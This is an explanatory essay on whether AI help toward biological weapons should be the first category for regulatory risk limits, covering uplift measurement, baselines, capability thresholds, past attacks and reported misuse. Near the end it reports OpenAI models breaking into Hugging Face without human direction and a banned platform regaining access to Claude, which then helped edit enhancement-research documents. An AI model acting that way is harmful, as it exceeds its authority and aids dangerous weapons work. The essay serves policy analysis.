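# Biological Weapon Uplift from AI as a Risk Category for Regulatory Thresholds

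## Uplift, risk categories and thresholds

Biological weapon uplift is the help an AI system gives a person in making or using a biological weapon, beyond what the person could find elsewhere. AI developers now test new models for it before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would give novices this help.

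Some researchers want regulators to set a limit on the risk itself. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) gives one in 100,000 as an illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons. Such a limit raises three questions: why biology should be the first AI risk to get one, how to assess experts' concerns, and what evidence could justify a particular number.

### Uplift is a comparison

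Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than with other available tools, usually the internet. A chatbot that correctly explains a laboratory technique may give no uplift if the same person would have found an equally good explanation with a search engine.

In a hypothetical trial, a thousand untrained people attempt a difficult laboratory task with only the internet, and 20 succeed. Another thousand attempt it with the internet and an AI system, and 40 succeed. The AI system has doubled the success rate, from 2% to 4%. It has also raised the rate by only two percentage points, and 960 people in the second group still failed. Both descriptions are correct, but someone who hears only one will probably get the wrong idea.

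The difference in percentage points is a better starting point for judging risk than the relative increase, because a rise from 0.001% to 0.002% is also a doubling. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be an enormous number of people, while a 5% rise in shark attack deaths would hardly show in the statistics. But an increase of two percentage points can still matter, since it means 20 more successes per thousand attempts. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people try and how much harm a success could cause.

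Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write this as a product:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The harm AI adds is this product with AI minus the same product without it. AI could change any of the three factors, but a study of success rates measures only P. Suppose one attempt happens every ten years, so N is 0.1. With the invented success rates, AI raises the expected frequency from one success in 500 years to one in 250. If AI also makes the task look easier, so that twice as many people try, the frequency becomes one in 125 years, four times the starting frequency. A trial with recruited volunteers would not measure the increase in attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

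The meaning of "uplift" is less settled than the definition above suggests. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations use the word. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any improvement in human performance from access to AI. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, uses the term only for help to bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between successive versions of a model, with no human in the comparison.

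There is also no agreement on how much uplift is enough to count. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) points out that the policies of the large developers, which are the Forum's members, use the terms "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift and leave the size to the developer's judgement. These terms don't specify whether an increase from 2% to 4% would count.

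### Assistants and biological design tools

Most public discussion of uplift concerns chat assistants, which run on large language models. These models learn from very large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language. An agent is the same kind of system, but it can also carry out a series of steps, such as searching the literature and then running software. A biological design tool instead learns from biological data, such as genetic or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological molecules. A chemist might use one to propose a new protein for a medicine.

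Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of AI assistants from those of biological design tools. Assistants may let more people do harm that is already possible, because they make existing knowledge more accessible, explain it at the reader's level and point out things the reader did not know to ask. Design tools could let skilled people do things that nobody can do at present, including making an agent more harmful than those found in nature. Sandbrink called many of these risks speculative at the time, and noted that the design tools of 2023 could design only proteins with fairly simple functions.

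The distinction affects what a piece of evidence can show. A trial in which novices do better with a chatbot is evidence about access, but it has almost no bearing on whether an expert with a design tool could produce something new. Likewise, a powerful design tool may be of little use to someone who cannot do the laboratory work needed to turn a design into a physical product. That work is a large part of the job because many designs fail when scientists test them.

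By 2026 the two kinds of system had begun to merge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes agents that operate specialised biological tools for users, and developers who build chat interfaces into design software. Sandbrink had expected this combination and considered it the most worrying case because it could enable more people to cause greater harm. It is unclear how far this has happened. The *Report* found little research on how much easier the new interfaces make the tools to use, and describes a continuing debate over whether harmful capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or enable novices.

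"Novice" generally means a person with little or no training in laboratory biology, but the definition varies across studies and policies. OpenAI's policy counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, which is considerably more background than a typical member of the public has.

### Baseline, added and residual risk

People could attempt biological attacks before modern AI existed, so the risk without AI is above zero. The baseline risk is the probability of a harm in a given period without the AI system in question. The added risk, which much of the literature calls "marginal risk", is the probability with the system minus that baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to models whose parameters anyone can download, and concluded that there was too little research to establish how much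 risk such models add to that of existing technologies.

Residual risk is what remains after safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or restricting who may use it. The term comes from ordinary risk management. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) traces it through the risk framework from NIST (the American standards agency) and Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

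It is easy to confuse added risk with residual risk. Suppose the yearly probability of some harm is 2% without a certain AI system and 4% with it, and the developer's safeguards lower the 4% to 2.5%. The residual risk is then 2.5%, of which half a percentage point is added risk. The developer could never meet a 1% limit on total risk, because the risk was already 2% before the system existed. If the limit were instead one percentage point of added risk, the developer would meet it with the safeguards but not without them. Koessler and colleagues think that limits should usually refer to added risk where AI worsens an existing danger.

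Uplift depends on the baseline it is measured against, and large developers were using at least three different baselines in May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's survey of their policies. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever research and tools were publicly available. A baseline of internet access also changes over time. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that search engines now include AI, so a comparison group with internet access may get AI help without anyone intending it.

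*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the main choice as one between a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Suppose a rule allows each release to add up to one percentage point to the current yearly probability of harm. If five models are released one after another and each adds half a point, all five pass, and the probability rises by 2.5 points in total. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe this danger as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

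A fixed baseline avoids the drift, but as years pass, a comparison with 2021 attributes to each new model a great deal of help that people could already get from its competitors. Withholding that one model would then prevent little. A regulator needs the fixed baseline to measure how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, though the moving baseline is better for measuring what a single release changes. Koessler and colleagues note that if companies may count the models they expect rivals to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

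### What a risk category is

In regulation, a risk category is a group of possible harms that a regulator handles together, with common tests and often a common limit. Koessler and colleagues use the term "type of risk" and note that it has no standard definition. A regulator can group harms by kind, such as deaths or economic damage, and then by cause, so that deaths from biological attacks and deaths from cyberattacks fall in separate categories. Under Wasil and colleagues' proposal, the regulator chooses the categories and their limits, and the developer must show that it stays within each limit.

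"Risk category" can mean a kind of harm or a regulatory class, which causes confusion. When the EU AI Act calls a system "high-risk", it places the system in a class with its own set of duties, and that class covers many kinds of harm. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses "tiers" for levels of expected harm that determine in advance which safeguards apply. Biological misuse is a category in the first sense, and cases within it could fall into any tier.

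The meaning of a risk limit depends on how its category is defined. The American space industry once had separate limits of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers of a rocket launch. It later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new limit looks more than three times as lenient, but it allows about the same overall risk. A limit for "biological weapons" would likewise need to specify which events it covers.

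The threshold would also need a time period. Koessler and colleagues consider twelve months a natural choice for AI companies, but point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years and so could fall outside that period. The threshold would also need a rule for deciding when a model has caused harm. The legal "but for" test, which asks whether the harm would have occurred without the model, also catches many cases in which the model played only a very minor part when used alone, so the regulator would have to say how direct the contribution must be.

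### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a developer must take further action, such as running more tests, adding safeguards or stopping. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what they measure. The quantities that are easier to measure are less directly related to the harm.

| Threshold | What it measures | Closeness to harm | Ease of measurement | Suggested use |
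| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute | Calculations used in training | Distant | Easy, and possible early in development | First filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | What the model can do | Nearer, but still a proxy | Moderate, through tests | Main trigger for safeguards |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Direct | Very hard | Guide for setting capability thresholds, and one consideration in decisions |

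A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which certain duties apply to a model. The EU AI Act uses 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Developers can count these operations and forecast the total before training starts. However, computation is only loosely related to a model's abilities, which are in turn only loosely related to the danger it poses. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that better algorithms may produce a high-risk system with less computation than people once thought necessary, and that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities while covering large harmless ones. The small models it misses could well include some biological design tools.

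A capability threshold is a stated ability that triggers additional safety measures once a model reaches it. One example is the ability to give a novice significant help towards a known biological weapon. Company policies mostly use capability thresholds, in large part because testers can look for such an ability. But the probability of harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society could respond. Two models with identical test scores can carry quite different risks if one has strict access controls and the other is open-weight, meaning that anyone can run and alter it.

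A risk threshold sets a limit in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. Under American aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Only this kind of threshold directly addresses what the public cares about. It also lets a regulator hold biological and cyber risks to the same standard, and makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that whatever risk it found was acceptable.

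The objections are mostly about measurement. There are few past incidents of AI-enabled harm to count, so estimates have to come from risk models and expert judgement. A company whose product depends on a low estimate also has a reason to produce one. Because of these problems, Koessler and colleagues advise against using risk thresholds as a strict rule for now. They suggest that the regulator or company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then map the routes from a model's abilities to harm, and use that map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and developers rely mainly on it in daily practice.

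Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm but seldom asked how likely that harm was. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats capability thresholds as implicit statements of how much risk a company will tolerate, and recommends stating that tolerance openly, ideally as a probability and a severity. This is hard to do for biology. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold from the wording of three companies' policies, but found insufficient evidence to support one.

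## Why biological misuse is often the first risk category

The American government singled out biology early, in its 2023 executive order on AI, which has since been revoked. The order required developers to report on models above a compute threshold. *Risky Business*, a report by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, points out that this threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data than for any other kind.

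Wasil and colleagues explain only briefly that they used biological weapons as their example because many AI experts were worried about them. They cite a 2023 Senate hearing at which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that the danger could arise within two to three years. Biological weapons come first in their table of possible limits, but the table is in alphabetical order. Major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems have the same limit as biological weapons, one in 100,000, and Wasil and colleagues say that the numbers do not rank the issues. Their proposal therefore supports including biological weapons as a risk category, but not putting them first.

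Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests criteria for choosing capability thresholds, which he calls "tripwires". He suggests that a good tripwire describes an ability that could plausibly lead to very serious harm and might appear fairly soon. The description should be clear enough to guide test designers, and the safeguards the ability calls for should be hard enough to need preparation. Two of his six tripwires concern chemical and biological weapons, and the others concern cyberattacks, persuasion and AI research. He calls the list a sketch that further analysis might overturn.

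### Severity

An attacker with explosives or poison generally needs more material to harm more people. An agent that spreads from person to person removes that constraint, so a small group could in principle cause harm far beyond its own resources. Sandbrink gives this as the reason biological risks may exceed chemical ones.

Covid-19 is the usual benchmark for how much harm a biological attack could do. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), also by Karnofsky, cites estimates that the pandemic caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and $13.8 trillion in lost output. His example of a very damaging cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, cost about $10 billion, less than a thousandth of that lost output. Karnofsky thinks the argument that damage could be very high is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of his other tripwires.

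A natural pandemic shows how much harm a contagious agent can do, but it is weak evidence of what an attacker would achieve. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would kill ten million people and has a yearly probability of one in a thousand. Its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, compared with 10 for a chemical attack that would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of one in ten. But if the probability of the pandemic is really one in ten million, its expected toll falls to one death a year and the chemical attack becomes the larger problem. The severity argument therefore depends on an accurate estimate of a very small probability. A regulator might still give extra weight to catastrophes, but that is a value judgement and should be stated as one.

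The argument also applies to only part of the category, because toxins do not spread between people, and neither do many of the bacteria that states have studied as weapons. Contagion can also discourage an attacker. Sandbrink notes that the United States never put its biological weapons of the 1960s into its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. This risk would not deter the few groups that want to kill indiscriminately.

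### Waiting for an incident

Society can often learn from the first cases of a new harm. If criminals start using AI to commit fraud, for example, Karnofsky argues that banks will probably spend more on detection before the losses become enormous. The Carnegie Endowment paper therefore recommends advance commitments for dangers where prevention is feasible and important, and describes them as a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

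A contagious agent leaves much less time to learn, because nobody can recall it after release and even the fastest Covid-19 vaccines took most of a year to develop and authorise. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model either, so a mistake in releasing one could be permanent.

This is a good reason to act before there is an incident to study, but it applies equally to loss of control over an AI system and hardly at all to a toxin. It is also a reason to do more than regulate AI. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, points out that pathogens can already cause widespread harm without AI, and recommends tools that counter biological threats whatever their source. Karnofsky accepts that strict enough controls on materials might make these weapons infeasible to produce, even with expert advice.

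### Knowledge as the barrier

Very few people have both the expertise and the desire to make a biological weapon, because each is rare. The Carnegie paper argues that if an AI model could replace a human expert adviser, anyone with access to the model could have that expertise.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, mention estimates that only 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Suppose one person in a million would carry out an attack if able to, and that willingness is unrelated to skill. The expected number of attackers would be 0.03 among 30,000 capable people, and 30 if AI made 30 million people capable. The one-in-a-million and 30 million figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a modest effect on ability could matter so much.

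The argument for putting biological misuse first assumes that a lack of advice is what holds people back. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey, into kinds that AI would affect differently. AI assistants may be largely unable to teach manual skills, such as pipetting. They could help more with small adjustments that scientists could describe but rarely write down, and with problems that require knowledge from several fields. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, lists laboratories, trained staff, specialised equipment and experimental validation as remaining barriers.

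A laboratory trial in 2025 gave some novices access to language models and found no uplift. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, analysed the participants' transcripts with RAND. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only obstacle. The result counts against the argument for 2025 models. It is less reassuring about later models, because it is much easier for developers to improve the accuracy of a model's advice than to give a novice practical laboratory skill.

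A lack of expertise also holds back people who want to make chemical weapons or break into computer networks. For cyberattacks, it is closer to being the only barrier, because the attacker needs no laboratory. The argument that AI could supply scarce expertise is therefore a reason to include biology, but on its own it would favour starting with cyber.

### An agreed prohibition

A regulator who wants to limit AI persuasion must first decide which persuasion is harmful. Karnofsky thinks that in some cases the best response to a highly persuasive model might be to let everyone use it, so that people who break the rules gain no advantage. Nobody makes a similar proposal for biological weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development and possession.

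National biosecurity rules already apply well before a product reaches the market. Under the American rules described in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an organisation must register before it possesses certain dangerous agents and must undergo a security assessment by the Attorney General. Requiring checks on an AI model before release would extend a familiar approach.

But the same consensus exists for chemical weapons, which have their own convention. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an earlier edition of the 2026 survey, notes that parties to the two conventions must prevent all chemical and biological weapons, while AI risk assessments often consider only events as large as a pandemic. If treaties are the reason for choosing the category, it should include chemical weapons too.

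Governments agree much less about biological research than about biological weapons. Much of this research is "dual-use", meaning it can help or harm. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine (report carried in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*). The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for verifying compliance, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it. A regulator who starts with biology avoids an argument about whether biological weapons are harmful, but still has to decide which requests a model should refuse and how to check that it refuses them.

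### Testing before release

Developers can test a model for dangerous biological abilities before releasing it. It is much harder to imagine a pre-release test for an economic shock or an unprecedented concentration of power, both listed in Wasil and colleagues' table.

The ideal test of biological uplift would ask capable people without relevant expertise to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. Karnofsky calls this impractical, most obviously because it would involve producing and releasing dangerous weapons. Researchers can instead give people laboratory tasks that use harmless organisms, or ask the model questions. The question tests are informative mainly when a model does badly, because a model that cannot answer basic questions would give poor advice. A model that does well might still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work.

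This has become a practical problem as models have improved. Anterola and colleagues found that version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, unlike earlier versions, does not specify in advance which test results would show that a model has passed a biological threshold. They also report an admission that, if one takes the wording of the threshold for novel weapons "at face value", many models already provide "significant help". Anthropic nevertheless judged that its Opus 4.7 model had not passed that threshold.

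Biological risks are easier to test than some social harms but harder than cyber risks, where testers can let a model attack a practice computer network and see whether it gets in. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biology at RAND, told the Financial Times that "you can't test biology end to end", because nobody can run a study in which someone builds a weapon.

### Were the threat models speculative?

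Peppin and colleagues, some of whom worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, asked in December 2024 whether the public evidence justified so much attention to biology. They examined two routes to harm, through language models and through biological design tools. They judged the accounts of both routes to be often speculative and the studies immature, and concluded that the models available at the time did not pose an immediate risk.

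Peppin and colleagues found four studies of the first route. One did not compare the AI model with the internet, so it could not measure uplift. They say that the other three found no significant increase in risk, although their table lists the significance of one result, Anthropic's finding of "minor uplift" from Claude 3, as unclear. Small studies can easily miss a real effect, so these results are weak evidence of either safety or danger. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies. None of the four tested whether better information led to success in physical work.

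The objection to the second route was that design tools were unreliable and needed expert users. Scientists had found that even protein structures predicted by the well-known AlphaFold system worked less well in drug design than those determined by experiment. Biological data are also expensive and often proprietary, so Peppin and colleagues expected slow and irregular progress.

They recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release, concentrating on models built or adapted for biology, and running realistic experiments with proper controls. They added that dismissing the possibility of future risk would be irresponsible.

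Some later work does what Peppin and colleagues asked for. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes a February 2026 paper in which Zhang and colleagues set out to compare novices using language models with novices who had only the internet. That study had a control group, but its tasks took place on a computer. The 2025 laboratory trial involved physical work, and its result was closer to Peppin and colleagues' view than to their opponents'.

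The evidence on design tools, by contrast, points to growing capability. The Hindustan Times also reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that killed bacteria. This makes it difficult to argue that the tools are too crude to design anything functional. But RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) notes that these viruses infect bacteria, not people, and specialists made them in well-equipped laboratories. The experiment is not evidence that a novice could do the same, or that anyone could design a human pathogen to order.

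Researchers have not yet met the demand for a whole-chain analysis. They can test parts of the chain and try to combine the results, but they cannot observe the complete process. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times in 2026 that there was still no scientific consensus on how much risk AI poses in biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider current safeguards sufficient.

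*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats Is a Lesson* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, points out that RAND's January 2024 report essentially reversed the tone of its assessment a year earlier, and treats this as a warning against premature regulation. However, the January report concerned the "current generation" of models, which much more capable ones have since replaced. Karnofsky's approach would also limit the cost of regulating too early. It requires expensive safeguards only once a model has a dangerous ability, so if the ability never appears, developers have lost little more than the cost of testing. This argument supports a capability threshold better than a numerical risk limit, which a developer would have to show it meets from the start.

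### The lone attacker with a virus

Other critics accept that AI could help people make weapons but argue that the category is too narrow. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a RAND commentary published in TIME that February, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that safety work has concentrated on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They say states and organised groups get less attention, as do chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread between people.

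Hersman and Nelson argue on technical grounds that a test for one type of weapon cannot replace a test for another. Making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus, so a model that is unhelpful for making a virus might still be useful for making a chemical weapon. Some companies publish results on pandemic risk without saying whether their models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson also worry about missed warnings, since someone who uses AI to plan a chemical attack today may later turn to biological weapons.

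Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, says that AI amplifies existing expertise when it helps researchers identify dangerous genetic changes. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* relays her remarks from The Guardian. On that view, the nearer danger is an organisation that already has laboratories and scientists. Breaking Defense (2026) argues for focusing on conventional weapons, an area where extremists and lone attackers have reportedly already used AI.

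The criticism is more justified for the tests than for the policies. Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical as well as biological weapons, and one of Karnofsky's tripwires concerns help for state programmes. Smaller attacks are also easier to learn from than a pandemic, so it is reasonable to treat them differently. Shifting attention towards states would carry its own risk. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the American military academy at West Point, senior officials before the attacks of September 2001 were so preoccupied with states such as Iraq that they discounted al-Qaeda. Biology could remain the first risk category under Hersman and Nelson's argument, provided that different weapons have separate tests and the limit specifies which attackers and agents it covers.

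### Cyber misuse came first

In 2026 the first clear alarm about dangerous AI abilities concerned cyberattacks. Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, hospitals and banks. The company gave selected firms and government agencies early access to repair their systems. When it released a related model, Fable, to the public two months later, the American government feared that users could bypass the safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and the company withdrew the model worldwide until the department lifted its restrictions.

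SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, published in August 2026, uses this episode to argue for earlier preparation in biology. Cyber experts had a fairly clear idea of which abilities would be dangerous, because a model can find a weakness, write the code to exploit it and act on a network directly. In biology, someone still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects the help models give to increase gradually, with no single point at which a model becomes dangerous. It wants independent testers to have access to new models and developers to use standard tests so that results are comparable. SecureBio does such testing itself, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but Guerra's remarks about the limits of biological testing support its account of the problem.

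In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without a human directing the attack. But Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen.

This weakens the claim that biology should come first because the danger there is nearest. It also puts two of the usual arguments in tension. If the point at which AI becomes dangerous in biology is hard to see, a regulator has more reason to prepare early, but cannot also choose biology for being easy to test. The better reason to prepare early is that mistakes in biology could take longer to remedy. Defenders who learned of Mythos's abilities could patch their software, whereas people exposed to a new pathogen might wait many months for a vaccine.

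### The cost to research

Safeguards against biological misuse can also hinder legitimate research. Fable passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic considers safer in those fields, so a researcher with an ordinary question may get a less capable assistant. The potential loss to research is large. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used protein language models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

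Karnofsky's standard is that safeguards should prevent enough expected damage to outweigh their downsides, including delayed or restricted benefits. He calls that a high bar. Nobody can say with confidence that a strict biological limit meets it, because both the damage prevented and the downsides are so uncertain. Over-restriction could even increase biological risk if it slows work on vaccines.

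Restricting who may use an ability would preserve more of its benefits than withholding it from everyone. SecureBio recommends verifying users before giving them access to advanced biological abilities, and testing that models still answer harmless questions. Amodei has suggested building on the procedures that pharmaceutical companies use for dangerous materials. This would probably work well for large companies and universities with established safety offices, but a small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to prove that it is legitimate. This compromise is not available for open-weight models.

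### First, or only included

Biology ranks above cyber because its harms could be more severe and harder to reverse, but this applies only to agents that spread between people. It doesn't place biology above loss of control, which could be as severe and as hard to reverse. The existing prohibition on biological weapons is a practical reason to begin with them, because a regulator doesn't have to settle a dispute about values first, but it is an equally good reason to begin with chemical weapons.

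The knowledge barrier and the possibility of testing justify including biology as a risk category, but not putting it first. Both apply at least as well to cyber, where the evidence of actual harm is also much stronger, so a regulator that wanted to address existing harms first would start with cyber. Starting with contagious agents makes sense for a regulator whose priority is to prevent the worst irreversible harms, provided that it does not treat a good result on a test involving viruses as evidence about toxins or chemical weapons.

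## What past attacks and reported misuse show

Very few groups or individuals have attacked people with biological weapons. Discussion focuses mostly on three cases from the past half-century, because investigators learned a good deal about the people and resources behind them.

### Three attacks

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious movement contaminated food at ten restaurants in Oregon with salmonella, hoping to make enough voters ill to win a county election. The movement had built a wealthy commune of several thousand people nearby, with its own medical laboratory. The attack made 751 people ill. Nobody died, mainly because the group had chosen a common cause of food poisoning that healthy adults usually survive. Health officials at first blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers. The authorities established the real cause about a year later, after the movement's leader accused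 his former aides.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to kill on a large scale, had roughly 10,000 members in Japan, some of them trained scientists, and assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In the early 1990s it tried to make biological weapons and released material in and around Tokyo several times, with no known deaths. In at least one release the bacteria were harmless. The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin killed 13 people according to The Irish Times, or 14 according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The attack could have killed far more people if the cult had not handled the release badly.

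In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores were mailed to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, acted alone. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had decades of experience and a well-equipped government laboratory. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, the letters contained warnings, and doctors gave antibiotics to thousands of people who might have inhaled spores.

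Aum had by far the most money and the strongest wish to kill, yet its biological weapons did the least harm. Only one of the three attacks killed anyone with a biological agent, and a specialist probably carried it out. The Rajneeshees needed only modest skill because they wanted to make people ill, not kill them. These cases suggest that expertise matters more than money, but three are too few to establish it.

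### Lack of skill or lack of intent

In her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, examines state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that money, materials and written instructions were not enough without skill. Scientists had to learn much of the work from colleagues who had already done it, and a team without such colleagues could spend years on problems that no publication mentioned. She also stresses management. Secrecy slows a programme down because it separates scientists from one another and from outsiders who could correct their mistakes.

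On this account, a chatbot that repeats published instructions adds little. A model that could replace the experienced colleague would matter much more, and laboratory trials with novices are designed to test whether models can do this.

The other explanation is that hardly anyone wants to carry out a biological attack. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism of any kind. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, but biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that people who have the skills do not necessarily want to use them. Most biologists have never done the kind of work a weapon would require, so the number of PhDs overstates the number of potential attackers.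 Still, many thousands of people probably have done such work, and almost none of them has attacked anyone.

AI could increase the number of attackers even if the second explanation is right and attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out. Suppose 10,000 people could carry out an attack and one in 10,000 of them would, or only 100 people could and one in 100 of them would. The expected number of attackers is one in both cases. If AI makes ten times as many people capable, and the newcomers are as willing as the others, the expected number rises to ten in both cases. A shortage of intent would protect against uplift only if the newcomers were less willing, or if most of the people who wanted to attack already had the skill.

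Intent can also depend on skill. Someone who wants to kill many people will probably choose a method that seems likely to work, which usually means guns or explosives. Aum put more effort into chemical weapons as its biological work failed. In the historical record, such people appear to have little interest in biology, but they might become interested if an AI system made a biological attack look feasible. The record therefore cannot separate lack of interest from lack of skill, and a regulator should not treat the present level of interest as fixed.

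### What fifty quiet years can exclude

None of the three attacks caused an epidemic, meaning a disease that kept spreading from person to person. No lone attacker is known to have caused one. The rule of three, a simple statistical method, shows how reassuring this is.

Let p be the probability of such an epidemic in any one year. Assume that p stays the same and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The probability of n years in a row without an epidemic is then (1 − p)^n. A high value of p would make a long quiet run very unlikely. By convention, statisticians exclude any value that would give the observed run a probability below 5%. The highest value they cannot exclude, known as the 95% upper bound, solves this equation:

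(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Fifty years without an event rule out only a yearly risk above about 6% (3/50, which approximates the exact bound of 5.8%).

The true risk could be far below the bound. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combines estimates for each step of an attack and puts the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group at 0.15% without further help from AI, a fortieth of the bound. The historical record can hardly confirm or refute this estimate, because the chance of 50 years without such an epidemic would be 93% if the yearly risk were 0.15% and still 61% if it were 1%. Ruling out a yearly risk above one in 100,000 by this method would take 300,000 years without such an epidemic.

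Both assumptions behind the rule are doubtful. Laboratory methods have become cheaper and easier since the 1970s, so the absence of a deliberate epidemic in a year back then is weaker evidence about the risk now. One event may also lead to others through imitation. The calculation also assumes that investigators would recognise a deliberate epidemic. The Oregon poisonings show that recognition can take a long time even when hundreds of people fall ill in one small area. If investigators had only a 50% chance of recognising a deliberate epidemic, the bound would double to 12%.

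The same rule can be applied to skilled people instead of years. Peppin and colleagues mention an estimate that 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. If that number stayed constant over half a century, it implies 1.5 million person-years. With no lone-attacker epidemic in that time, the upper bound is about two epidemics per million skilled people per year. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people who were no more willing to use it, the bound would allow 60 such epidemics a year. Nobody expects anything close to that, but the past cannot rule it out because it contains no period in which so many people had the ability.

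### Scientists who used Claude

Unlike historians, AI companies can see what people ask for before any attack takes place. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes no other company had publicly shared such evidence before.

The first case began in May 2026, when an automated filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to host the proposed research, which aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research could lead to better vaccines or to a more dangerous virus. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access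 within days. Claude later helped edit documents from the same line of research.

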